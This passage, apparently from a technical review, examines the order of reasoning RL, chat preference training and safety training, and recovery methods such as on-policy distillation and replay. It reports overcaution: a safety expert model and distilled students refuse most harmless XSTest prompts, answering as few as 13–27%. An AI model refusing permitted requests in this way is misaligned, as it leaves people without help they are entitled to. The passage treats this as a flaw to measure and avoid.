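| Maths only (4) | 60.3 | 8.1 |
| Chat only (2) | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat only (4) | 58.7 | 50.7 |
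| Maths (2), then chat (2) | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Maths (4), then chat (2) | 60.9 | 39.3 |
| Chat (2), then maths (2) | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Chat (4), then maths (2) | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| Chat (4), then maths (4) | 60.0 | 40.3 |
| Mixed (2) | 58.9 | 38.0 |

When chat came first, the maths stage lowered the chat score by 6.9 points, from 47.9 to 41.0. When maths came first, the chat stage lowered the maths score by only 1.3 points, but the chat score reached just 38.3, which is 9.6 points below the chat-only model. Cai and colleagues report a corresponding shortfall of 1.3 points for maths training after chat, although the averages in their appendix give 0.9. They conclude that forgetting is worse when chat comes first, and that rigidity, the shortfall in learning the second skill, is worse when maths comes first.

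The conclusion about forgetting depends on whether it is measured in points or as a share of the gap between the chat-only and maths-only models. The chat-only model led by 44.6 points on chat, while the maths-only model led by only 6.5 on maths, so chat scores had much further to fall. As a share of these gaps, forgetting was 15% for chat in one order and 20% for maths in the other. The difference in rigidity remains on this measure, at 22% for chat and 14% for maths.

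Even the 14% may be noise. The model trained on chat and then maths beat the maths-only model on MATH500 (78.2 to 77.2) and on GSM8K (92.2 to 91.8). Its lower average comes entirely from AIME, where it scored 10.8 against 15.0. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, that is a difference of five correct answers in 120 attempts. So there is no good evidence that chat training limited what this model could learn about maths.

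Training on chat before maths did slightly better overall, averaging 42.0 across 11 benchmarks against 39.7 for the reverse order. About two-thirds of that lead comes from tests of general knowledge and logic puzzles, which neither stage trained. The 2.7-point lead on chat comes from AlpacaEval. The two orders were level on WildBench, and maths first was better at creative writing.

Stage length mattered at least as much as order. Four epochs of chat followed by two of maths gave the best sequential result on both scores. Extending the maths stage to four epochs lowered the chat score by 6.9 points and did not raise the maths score. A developer who puts preference training first therefore has a reason to stop reasoning RL once its benefit levels off.

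### The entropy explanation and an alternative

Cai and colleagues attribute rigidity to low policy entropy. Entropy usually fell during their maths training and rose during their chat training. They argue that a chat stage after maths therefore had less varied responses to reinforce, so they recommend starting with chat. Their measurements fit this account, since entropy during chat training was lower in the model that had already trained on maths than in the chat-only model. But they did not vary entropy separately, so something else could have caused both the low entropy and the low chat score. They could have tested this by adding an entropy bonus to the maths stage and checking whether the model then caught up with the chat-only model during later chat training.

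The KL penalty is another possible cause. The main maths runs appear to have had no penalty, while chat training used a coefficient of 0.001. Cai and colleagues also reset the reference model between stages. When chat followed maths, the penalty therefore pulled training towards the maths-trained model, which was poor at chat, whereas in the chat-only run it pulled towards the base model. This could have held down the chat score after maths. In the reverse order, the maths stage apparently had no penalty to keep it close to the chat-trained model, which could have added to forgetting. These effects may be small because the coefficient is small, but they are in the same direction as both asymmetries that Cai and colleagues report.

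### A different result with Llama

Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, using easier maths problems. The chat-only row comes from an earlier method that they treat as equivalent to their own chat training.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | Chat | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 5.0 | 29.2 | 18.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then maths | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
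| Mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |

With Llama, training on maths first scored 6.4 points higher overall than training on chat first, almost three times the lead that chat first had with Qwen. When the maths stage came second, it wiped out the chat score. Llama showed no rigidity, since the model trained on maths and then chat scored higher on chat than the model trained only on chat. The advice to train on chat first therefore rests on one model, and following it with Llama would have seriously damaged performance.

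Other work also suggests that results may not transfer between model families. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL on the same maths data moved Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths.

Cai and colleagues also tested three stages. When they trained Qwen on chat, then maths, then instruction following, its maths score was 59.9. When they swapped the first two stages, it was 0.9. They attribute such losses to interference between domains, but a score near zero could also mean that the model had stopped giving answers in a form the grader could read.

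Their experiments with formatting, a minor detail of the first stage's reward, make this plausible. When that stage rewarded maths responses only for being correct, maths performance fell sharply during the later chat stage, as if the chat stage had caused forgetting. When responses also had to put their reasoning and answer inside the right tags, maths performance kept rising during the chat stage.

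### Mixed batches and conflicting gradients

The mixed run scored between the two orders on both models, with an overall average of 40.4 for Qwen and 25.9 for Llama. Mixing is therefore a fairly good option for a developer who lacks the resources to test both orders.

Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen with maths and chat in ratios of 1:9 and 9:1. More maths data steadily improved the maths score, but even with 90% maths the model scored below the one trained only on maths. The chat score had no simple relationship to the share of chat data, so adjusting the ratio could not remove the interference.

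The mixed training run kept the original base model as its KL reference throughout, while the sequential runs reset theirs. The sequential models could therefore move further from the base model for the same penalty, which may explain some of the mixed run's shortfall.

Cai and colleagues compared the gradients of the two domains to explain the interference. The gradients conflicted frequently throughout training, meaning that their inner product was negative and a small step along one would lower the other domain's reward. They also differed in length, which lets the longer one dominate the update.

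Gradient surgery, an older method from multi-task learning, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. SAVeR2, the safety method described earlier, corrects only the safety gradient in this way, but here the correction applies to both domains. If the maths gradient g_m and the chat gradient g_c conflict, the maths gradient becomes

g_m′ = g_m − (g_m · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

The method corrects g_c in the same way and updates the model with the sum of the two corrected gradients.

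Suppose the model has only two weights, with g_m = (1, 0) and g_c = (−2, 2). The inner product is −2, so the gradients conflict. Their plain sum is (−1, 2). Its inner product with g_m is −1, so this update makes maths worse, and its inner product with g_c is 6. After the correction, g_m′ is (0.5, 0.5), g_c′ is (0, 2) and their sum is (0.5, 2.5). The inner products are now 0.5 with g_m and 4 with g_c, so maths improves, and chat improves by a third less than with the plain sum.

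In general, if θ is the angle between two conflicting gradients, a small corrected step raises the reward in domain k in proportion to

‖g_k‖² sin²θ

This is never negative, so neither domain gets worse on that batch. But as the gradients approach exact opposition (θ = 180 degrees), the improvement in both domains shrinks to zero, because the correction can only make progress that the two domains share.

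Cai and colleagues apply the correction separately to each module of the network, such as one layer's attention block, because the whole-model method can miss conflicts. If the inner product is +3 in one module and −2 in another, the total is +1 and the whole-model method does nothing. Their version raised the overall average by 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama compared with plain mixing. Most of this gain came from gradient surgery itself, since the whole-model method scored only 0.7 points lower for Qwen and 0.1 lower for Llama.

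### Order among reasoning domains

Order can matter even when software can check every answer, not just when rewards differ as much as they do between maths and chat. *When Domains Interact* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems each in maths, science and logic, without a KL penalty, so there was no reference model to choose.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
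| Each domain alone (three models) | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, maths, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Maths, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Maths, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, maths | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, maths | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, maths, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

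The best and worst orders differ by 13.7 points on average. Among the sequential runs, logic scored highest when the model learned it first, contrary to the common assumption that a skill is safest in the last stage. When logic came last, after science and maths, it reached only 63.8, compared with 88.1 for a model trained on logic alone. Since no training followed logic in that run, the 24-point gap reflects rigidity (earlier training making logic harder to learn) rather than forgetting.

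The mixed run had the best average, though the best order scored higher on maths. The same pattern held when puzzles replaced logic. The mixed run then averaged 47.7, while the six orders averaged between 41.4 and 47.0.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found much less interference. Its experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base and covered maths, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks, all with checkable rewards. A model trained on a mix of these domains scored 81.2 on AIME 2024, compared with 77.7 for a model trained on maths alone. The mixed model also beat the single-domain models on instruction following and agent tasks, but was slightly worse than the coding model at coding. It trained for 1,000 steps and each single-domain model for 400, so each single-domain model had less training in total but more in its own domain.

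Differences in the starting models may explain much of the contrast. The models in *To Mix or To Merge* had first undergone SFT on 14 million examples covering chat and most of the later RL domains, while those in *When Domains Interact* and in Cai and colleagues' study went straight from pretraining to RL. A base model still has to learn how to format its reasoning and answers, and training on each new domain may disrupt that formatting. Production models have nearly always had extensive SFT, so the large order effects in base models may overstate what a developer would see. *To Mix or To Merge* did not vary the order of the domains, so it does not test this explanation.

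### Helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, June 2026) tested the order of preference and safety training. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two sets of human preferences. In one, people had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and in the other, the less harmful. Each stage used up to 9,000 pairs and updated only LoRA adapters, small added matrices with about 1% as many parameters as the model.

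Bhandari and colleagues measured how much training had widened the gap between the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻:

margin = β · [ log (π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − log (π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)) ]

where π₀ is the model before any of this training and β is 0.3. A margin of zero means no change. They reset DPO's reference model between stages, but always measured the margin against π₀, so the scores are comparable.

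| Order | Harmlessness after stage 1 | Harmlessness after stage 2 | Helpfulness after stage 1 | Helpfulness after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness first | 0.925 | 0.707 | −0.508 | 0.283 |
| Helpfulness first | −0.362 | 0.609 | 0.731 | 0.228 |

Training harmlessness first led to a 23.6% drop in the harmlessness margin during helpfulness training, compared with a 68.8% drop in the helpfulness margin when the order was reversed. It also produced the better final model on both measures, including harmlessness, which had been trained earlier.

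By the usual definition, the model also showed rigidity, because its helpfulness margin reached 0.283 when helpfulness training came second and 0.731 when it was the only stage. But the second stage raised the margin by 0.791, slightly more than the same training did from the original model. The final margin was lower because harmlessness training had pushed it below zero before the second stage began, not because the model had become harder to train. The same was true when the order was reversed. A longer second stage might fix this kind of rigidity, but it might not help a model that has stopped exploring.

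Training for harmlessness first has a small advantage in the share of test pairs that moved in the right direction. The final models differ by 1.7 percentage points on harmlessness and 2.4 on helpfulness, with 1,000 pairs for each and one training run per order. Bhandari and colleagues also computed the margins from the probabilities of fixed responses, not from text the models wrote, so a 68.8% fall in the margin doesn't mean that users would find the model 68.8% less helpful.

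Results on other data varied widely. With a second safety dataset, whose preferred responses were often clear refusals, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9 during later helpfulness training. When the two objectives were instruction following and honesty, each improved while the model trained on the other. A strong, unambiguous safety signal seems to survive later training better than a weak one, and the strength of the signal may matter more than when the safety stage comes.

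In all eight runs, the gradients of the current and previous objectives were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, so gradient conflict doesn't seem to explain the forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model drifted because it no longer saw the earlier data. They measured only the adapters' gradients, at a few points and on one fixed batch, so they can't rule out small conflicts that add up. If they are right, gradient surgery would do little for this kind of forgetting, and a developer would do better to keep some of the earlier data in training.

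Two other studies had broadly similar findings. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) used its own training method in both orders and reports average scores of 86.25% with harmlessness first and 82.09% with helpfulness first, which it describes as comparable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept their safety gains through later helpfulness training. But the agents did not learn strategies that were both safe and helpful when trained in any order or on both at once, although the training data contained examples of such strategies.

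These experiments can help developers decide whether to put safety training before or after preference training, particularly in a pipeline that uses DPO. They don't show where reasoning RL should go, because none of Bhandari and colleagues' objectives rewards the model for answers checked to be correct, and DPO doesn't train on fresh samples from the model. Chen and colleagues found that training on fresh samples can change how much a model forgets.

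### No test of reasoning RL against safety RL

No published experiment appears to swap the order of reasoning RL and safety RL while keeping the data, the starting model and the number of steps the same. Huang and colleagues did safety training only after reasoning training, and they used SFT instead of RL. Ding and colleagues compared staged with joint training, but they divided the stages into images and text.

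*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It adds safety training before the usual post-training begins, then runs GRPO on 5,000 prompts, either a mixture of safety and general prompts or general prompts alone. Leaving out the safety prompts and rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for an ordinary Qwen3-4B base model, but by only 1.4 points for the model with early safety training. The effect of early safety training can evidently last through a later RL stage that doesn't train for safety. But the experiment didn't test putting safety training last, or following early safety training with a long course of RL on maths or agent tasks.

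A proper test would need at least five runs from one instruct model: reasoning RL alone, safety RL alone, both orders, and a mixed run. All five would have to treat the KL reference the same way, which Cai and colleagues' runs did not. Tests after each stage would need to cover needless refusals as well as harmful answers and reasoning. Cai and colleagues' results with Qwen and Llama suggest repeating the experiment on a second model family before generalizing.

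## Recovery stages after sequential RL, distillation and replay

Controlled tests have found no order that suits every model, and few developers can try several orders at full scale. Some developers now train in sequence, accept some forgetting, and then repair it in a recovery stage that uses earlier checkpoints as teachers. Others limit forgetting during each new stage by replaying old prompts or solutions.

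### GLM-5's final stage

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, in February 2026. After SFT, its pipeline starts with reasoning RL, which uses no KL penalty and mixes roughly equal shares of maths, science, code and problems that need tools. The next stage is agentic RL on software engineering, terminal and search tasks. General RL then rewards factual and logical correctness, natural and empathetic conversation, and quality on tasks such as writing and translation. This stage also uses responses by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model output tends to make the writing verbose and formulaic.

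*GLM-5* (2026) warns that training for one goal after another can steadily degrade earlier skills. Its pipeline therefore ends with on-policy cross-stage distillation. The final checkpoints of earlier stages serve as teachers, and the prompts come from those teachers' RL training sets. For example, the reasoning RL checkpoint would be the teacher for a problem from the reasoning RL set.

DeepSeek-V4 also ends with on-policy distillation, but its teachers are specialists that DeepSeek trained in parallel. GLM-5's teachers are earlier versions of the student, so the distillation is meant to restore only skills that the student once had.

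### How a teacher scores each token

The distillation stage keeps the loss function from reasoning RL and changes only the advantage. For each token y_t that the student samples, the advantage is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens before y_t. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The advantage is log(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, and the update makes the token more likely. If the student gave another token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30 and the update makes that token much less likely. Where the two models agree, the advantage is zero.

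The average advantage at a position, over all tokens the student might sample, is −KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher). In the second example, suppose only one other token is possible. The student gives it probability 0.5 and the teacher 0.95, so its advantage is +0.64. The average is (−2.30 + 0.64)/2 = −0.83, and the KL divergence is 0.83. Training at that position shrinks the divergence towards zero. The divergence is the same quantity as the KL penalty in ordinary RL, with the teacher as the reference model and no reward to counteract it.

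Distillation needs only one response per prompt because it computes an advantage for each token by comparison with the teacher. GRPO compares each response's reward with the group mean, so in a group of one the advantage is always zero. GLM-5 used a group size of 1 and a batch size of 1,024 for distillation, compared with 32 and 32 for reasoning RL. If both batch sizes count prompts, each distillation step uses the same number of responses as a reasoning RL step but covers 32 times as many prompts.

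The teacher also provides a signal when a correctness reward provides none. If the student fails a problem on every attempt, all the GRPO advantages are zero, but a teacher that can solve the problem still gives low probabilities to the tokens where the student goes wrong. This helps in a recovery stage because the skills most in need of repair may be ones the student now rarely shows. However, the formula scores only sampled tokens, so if the student has almost stopped producing a certain kind of response, that response returns mainly as training makes the alternatives less likely.

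*GLM-5* gives no scores from before and after the distillation stage, so outside readers can't tell how much that stage recovered. The finished model is about level with its predecessor, GLM-4.7, on AIME 2026 (92.7 against 92.9) and GPQA Diamond (86.0 against 85.7), and far ahead on agent tasks. These results are consistent with reasoning having survived the later stages, but GLM-5's new and much larger base model could have hidden a loss.

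### Three teachers in the middle of Nemotron-Cascade 2

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 pipeline, published in March 2026, puts distillation after instruction-following RL and a short mixed stage, but before RLHF and the later technical stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports noticeable swings in benchmark scores during sequential RL. For example, some stages with checkable rewards lowered entropy and shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its maths.

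| Teacher | Checkpoint | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The original SFT model | A public maths dataset |
| Preference | The SFT model after a separate run of RLHF | RLHF data |
| Multi-domain | A model from the RL stages just completed | Data from those stages |

Only the maths teacher is used purely to recover lost performance. The multi-domain teacher helps keep the newest gains, and the preference teacher adds a skill the main sequence has not trained yet. All three descend from the same SFT model as the student, so they share its vocabulary and tend to write similar text. Qwen3's developers relied on a similar match between data and model when they reused the model's own reasoning as SFT data.

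NVIDIA compared distillation with ordinary RLHF from the same starting checkpoint, using version 2 of ArenaHard, which scores hard prompts and creative writing separately.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched RLHF on creative writing and beat it by 4.8 points on hard prompts, in a third of the steps. Each step also used fewer responses, 512 instead of the 2,048 normally used in NVIDIA's RL stages. Distillation is evidently a fast way to move a skill from one checkpoint to another, but the comparison leaves out the RLHF run needed to train the preference teacher in that skill first.

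The maths comparison also favours distillation, but it is less convincing because the two methods differ by less than a third of one problem. When NVIDIA trained on maths alone, GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 91.0 in 25 steps, while distillation reached 92.0, the teacher's level, within 30 steps.

The main experiments used four responses to each of 128 prompts. NVIDIA later found that using one response to each of 512 prompts made training slightly more stable and gave similar final results. This supports GLM-5's choice of a single response per prompt.

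NVIDIA puts the recovery stage before the final code and software-engineering RL, which has the drawback that no recovery follows that training. The finished model doesn't appear to have suffered. It scored 92.4 on AIME 2025, 88.2 on ArenaHard's hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing, all higher than in the distillation experiments.

### Five stages of distillation without replay

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) compared several ways to prevent or repair forgetting in one small model. The student was a 1.5B reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Five public expert models, all trained from that student, taught it logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following, in that order. Each stage lasted 20 or 21 steps. The stages used on-policy distillation instead of RL, so the results show how training on a sequence of subjects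 causes forgetting, but not how much forgetting a sequence of RL rewards would cause.

Without any protection, the safety stage did the most harm. The average over nine logic, maths and code benchmarks fell from 49.10 to 39.52, a severe case of the safety tax. It then rose to 45.51 during instruction-following training, although no teacher model covered those subjects. This rebound suggests that part of the loss came from how the model presented its answers. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks for which Qiu gave credit only to boxed answers, the score fell from 60.31 to 31.85 in the safety stage.

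Developers can't count on such a rebound. In *ACLArena*'s four-stage sequence, the instruction-following stage restored much of the lost search ability but little of the lost maths ability. It raised the AIME 2026 score only to 10.21, compared with 25.83 after the maths stage.

### Replay with the previous model as teacher

Qiu's remedy was to replay prompts from earlier subjects during each new stage. On these prompts, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from the end of the previous stage. During the safety stage, for example, the safety expert is the teacher on safety prompts, and the model from the end of the code stage is the teacher on a sample of old logic, maths and code prompts. The developer needs to keep only one old model and the old prompts, not their answers.

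The usual KL penalty keeps a model close to its earlier version only on the new stage's prompts. Replay penalizes almost the same divergence on the old prompts, where the forgetting happens. It also makes each stage a partly mixed run, in which the training on old subjects only penalizes change.

In the lower-compute version, one replay step follows every three steps of new training, and the earlier subjects share those replay steps. In the higher-compute version, every earlier subject gets seven replay steps in every stage. Qiu also tested a 35-step recovery stage like GLM-5's, in which each subject's prompts go to the checkpoint saved at the end of that subject's stage.

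| Training | Steps | Logic | Maths | Code | Safety | Instruction following | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 104 | 42.70 | 32.66 | 61.16 | 39.30 | 36.34 | 42.87 |
| Shared replay | 132 | 45.89 | 35.32 | 63.71 | 48.66 | 36.29 | 46.66 |
| Seven replay steps per subject | 174 | 45.82 | 38.37 | 67.52 | 53.34 | 35.10 | 48.95 |
| No replay, then recovery | 139 | 45.96 | 37.30 | 66.54 | 53.58 | 35.39 | 48.64 |
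| All five experts together | 208 | 46.28 | 38.24 | 65.79 | 55.32 | 34.70 | 49.02 |

Shared replay raised the average by 3.80 points. Safety gained the most, at 9.36 points, and instruction following, the newest subject, was unchanged. The safety gain is surprising because only one of the 28 replay steps used safety prompts. A likely reason is that all seven replay steps in the last stage used the model from the safety stage as the teacher, so even the steps on maths or code may have kept the student close to that model.

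The last three rows differ by less than about 0.46 points, which Qiu treats as noise. Enough replay therefore worked as well as a recovery stage, and both matched training on all the subjects together. Adding a recovery stage after the seven-step version of replay gained only 0.28 points, and doubling the length of recovery after training without replay didn't help.

The choice between them is then mostly one of cost. With b replay steps for each earlier subject in each stage, K stages need

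b · K(K − 1)/2

replay steps in total. For b = 7, that is 70 steps over five stages and 735 over fifteen, more than twice the 315 or so steps of new training. A recovery stage for fifteen subjects would take only 105 steps, but the developer would have to keep all fifteen checkpoints. Storing checkpoints is cheap next to training a large model, so recovery looks like the better choice for a long pipeline. Replay suits a developer who is updating a released model and no longer has its earlier teachers.

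These results also suggest that much of the advantage of parallel specialists over sequential training may come from comparing them with a sequence that had no recovery stage. *MOPD* (2026), from Xiaomi and three universities, trained specialists separately with RL and distilled them into one Qwen3-30B-A3B student. This beat sequential RL, mixed RL, SFT on the specialists' output and merging their weights. Qiu cites scores of 0.937 for MOPD and 0.775 for sequential RL, on a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 is the level of each subject's own specialist. But the sequential run had no recovery stage, and in Qiu's experiment, adding one closed nearly all of a similar gap.

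Qiu merged the five experts' weight changes without further training, and the resulting model averaged 52.29, higher than every trained version. Conditions were close to ideal for merging, because the experts differed from the student by no more than 0.5% of the size of its weights. When Qiu instead merged the experts one stage at a time, the resulting model gave safe answers to only 19.6% of the dangerous requests in StrongREJECT.

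Qiu's results all come from one small model and one order of subjects. They support repair as a general approach, but they don't establish whether a large model would need the same amount of replay.

### Replay within a single RL stage

Forgetting can happen even when the training data never changes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found that models trained by RL on one task at a time lost the ability to solve problems they had solved earlier in the same run. As a model improves, different problems supply the learning signal. Once the model always solves a problem, its advantage under GRPO is zero, so training stops reinforcing the solution and updates on other problems can erode it.

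An ordinary accuracy score hides this because new successes offset the losses. Shen and colleagues therefore tracked each problem separately. If m(q, t) is the chance of solving problem q at checkpoint t, the unrecovered loss is the average of

max over s ≤ t of m(q, s) − m(q, t)

which is the gap between the best success rate so far and the current one. A model that could once solve a problem 80% of the time and now solves it 50% of the time has lost 30 points on it, whatever has happened elsewhere.

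One experiment isolated the effect of order by using successful solutions from RL runs for SFT, either in the order RL had produced them or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths, the unrecovered loss was 7.9 points in the original order and 3.6 when shuffled. So the order of examples within a stage matters, as well as the order of the stages.

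In actual RL, a developer can't shuffle solutions the model has not yet written, so Shen and colleagues used replay. They stored the model's correct solutions and, at each RL update, added an SFT loss on a sample of them with a weight of 0.1. The sampling favours problems the model rarely solves, with a delay before the same problem can be chosen again. Some of the results are below, where pass@64 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

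| Model and task | Unrecovered loss, without → with replay | Accuracy, without → with replay | Pass@64, without → with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 17.5 → 4.5 | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 7.7 → 1.7 | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 9.1 → 6.6 | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, number puzzles | 0.2 → 1.7 | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 |

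Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings and raised pass@64 in all eight. The exception was the number puzzles, where the model forgot little under ordinary RL because it stopped learning within about 150 steps. It no longer produced correct answers to the puzzles it had forgotten, so it could not learn from them. Replay kept the old solutions available, and accuracy nearly doubled.

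Replay also worked better than a KL penalty on maths, where the model trained with the penalty learned less and still forgot more. A penalty towards the base model can protect only what the base model could already do, whereas the stored solutions include skills the model learned during RL.

The gain in pass@64 matters for later RL stages, which can reinforce only what the model still samples. But Shen and colleagues measured losses only in logic, maths, code and number puzzles. They didn't test whether replay preserves refusals or preference scores. A developer could store good refusals in the same way, but would need a judge instead of an answer key to choose them.

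### What the teacher passes on

Distillation can restore a behaviour only if the teacher still has it, and it also passes on the teacher's faults. In Qiu's results, for example, the safety expert gave safe responses to 98.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of needless refusal, but answered only 25.2% of the harmless ones.

| Training | Safe responses to unsafe prompts (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
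|---|---|---|
| Safety expert | 98.0 | 25.2 |
| Sequence without replay | not given | 94.7 |
| Shared replay, all variants | 71.5 to 84.9 | 70.9 to 83.1 |
| Seven-step replay, or any version with the 35-step recovery | 96.9 to 98.8 | 16.0 to 26.8 |

Recovery made the student safer but also brought back nearly all of the expert's needless refusals. After a longer recovery of 70 steps, the student answered only 13.4% of the harmless prompts, fewer than the expert did. Much of this doesn't show in Qiu's main safety average, because two of its three tests reward refusal. When Qiu gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, shared replay averaged 48.51 across all 14 tests and recovery averaged 46.89, whereas recovery had scored higher in the main results. Shared replay was probably the better method for an assistant that people are supposed to use.

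*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) also finds that the main bottleneck in safety distillation is the teacher, more than the mix of training data. Adding the original model as another teacher didn't solve the problem, as the student ended up less safe than one teacher and less expressive than the other. This favours using a single teacher for each prompt, as NVIDIA does.

A student can surpass its teacher, though. In *EOPSA* (2026), a 1.7B Qwen3 model overtook its fixed teacher on safety after about 200 steps. Updating the teacher with the student's improved weights lowered the average reasoning score from 60.49% to 55.44%, so a teacher can be useful because it hasn't changed. Qiu's replay, by contrast, replaces its teacher after every stage, so anything lost in one stage is also missing from the target in the next.

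How the teacher passes on a behaviour matters too. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a 1.7B teacher with safety built into its pretraining and a student of the same size with ordinary pretraining. The student resisted attacks better when the teacher scored the student's own responses than when the student was trained on the teacher's responses. Training on the teacher's responses could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training would. A developer who wants to restore an earlier checkpoint's refusals should therefore have that checkpoint score the current model's responses, instead of fine-tuning on the checkpoint's old ones.

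The prompts also have to cover the lost behaviour. Distilling from a maths teacher on maths prompts alone gives no direct signal about refusals or tone, but the changes to shared weights can still affect both. *ACLArena* found persistent trade-offs of this kind, in which recovering one ability could degrade others. A developer also has to notice a loss before choosing prompts to repair it, and losses are hard to notice in behaviour that the regular benchmarks don't measure.

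### Recovery after safety training

A developer who ends with safety training may want to add a recovery stage to regain reasoning ability lost during it. If the reasoning teacher dates from before the safety training, this stage could undo some of that training. Suppose safety training has raised the probability of the first token of a refusal to 0.9 on some harmful request, and the older teacher gives that token a probability of 0.3. If the request is among the prompts used with that teacher, the token's advantage is log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, and distillation trains the model to refuse less often.

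Sending only maths and code prompts to the older teacher avoids this direct effect, but not the indirect one, in which training on maths changes how the model responds to other prompts. Qiu's results suggest that recovery can weaken the most recent training, which in that sequence was instruction following. Recovery lowered the instruction-following score by 0.95 to 1.71 points in five of the six configurations, even though the newest model was the teacher for those prompts. The other four-fifths of the steps used older teachers. Safety would be in the same position as instruction following in a pipeline that ended with safety training. However, Qiu always included a safety teacher in the recovery stage, so the study doesn't show how reasoning teachers alone would affect refusals.

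Neither *GLM-5* nor *Nemotron-Cascade 2* names a safety teacher or reports safety scores from before and after distillation. The stated aims of GLM-5's general RL don't include safety, and its main evaluation has no safety benchmark. NVIDIA's preference teacher may partly serve as a safety teacher, because the RLHF data includes some synthetic safety examples and the distillation stage draws prompts from the same pool. Both developers could measure distillation's effect on safety with little extra work, since they already have the checkpoints from before and after it. They would need to test harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a result like Qiu's would look like a complete success on harmful prompts alone.

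Another option is to finish combining skills before the last round of safety training. *ACLArena* describes a pipeline with a final safety stage, although its experiments stop before that stage. It also describes how Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft fine-tuned a model on filtered responses from several specialist models, then ran a light stage of RL on safety, needless refusals and style. It kept some science and coding problems in that last stage to protect the model's reasoning.
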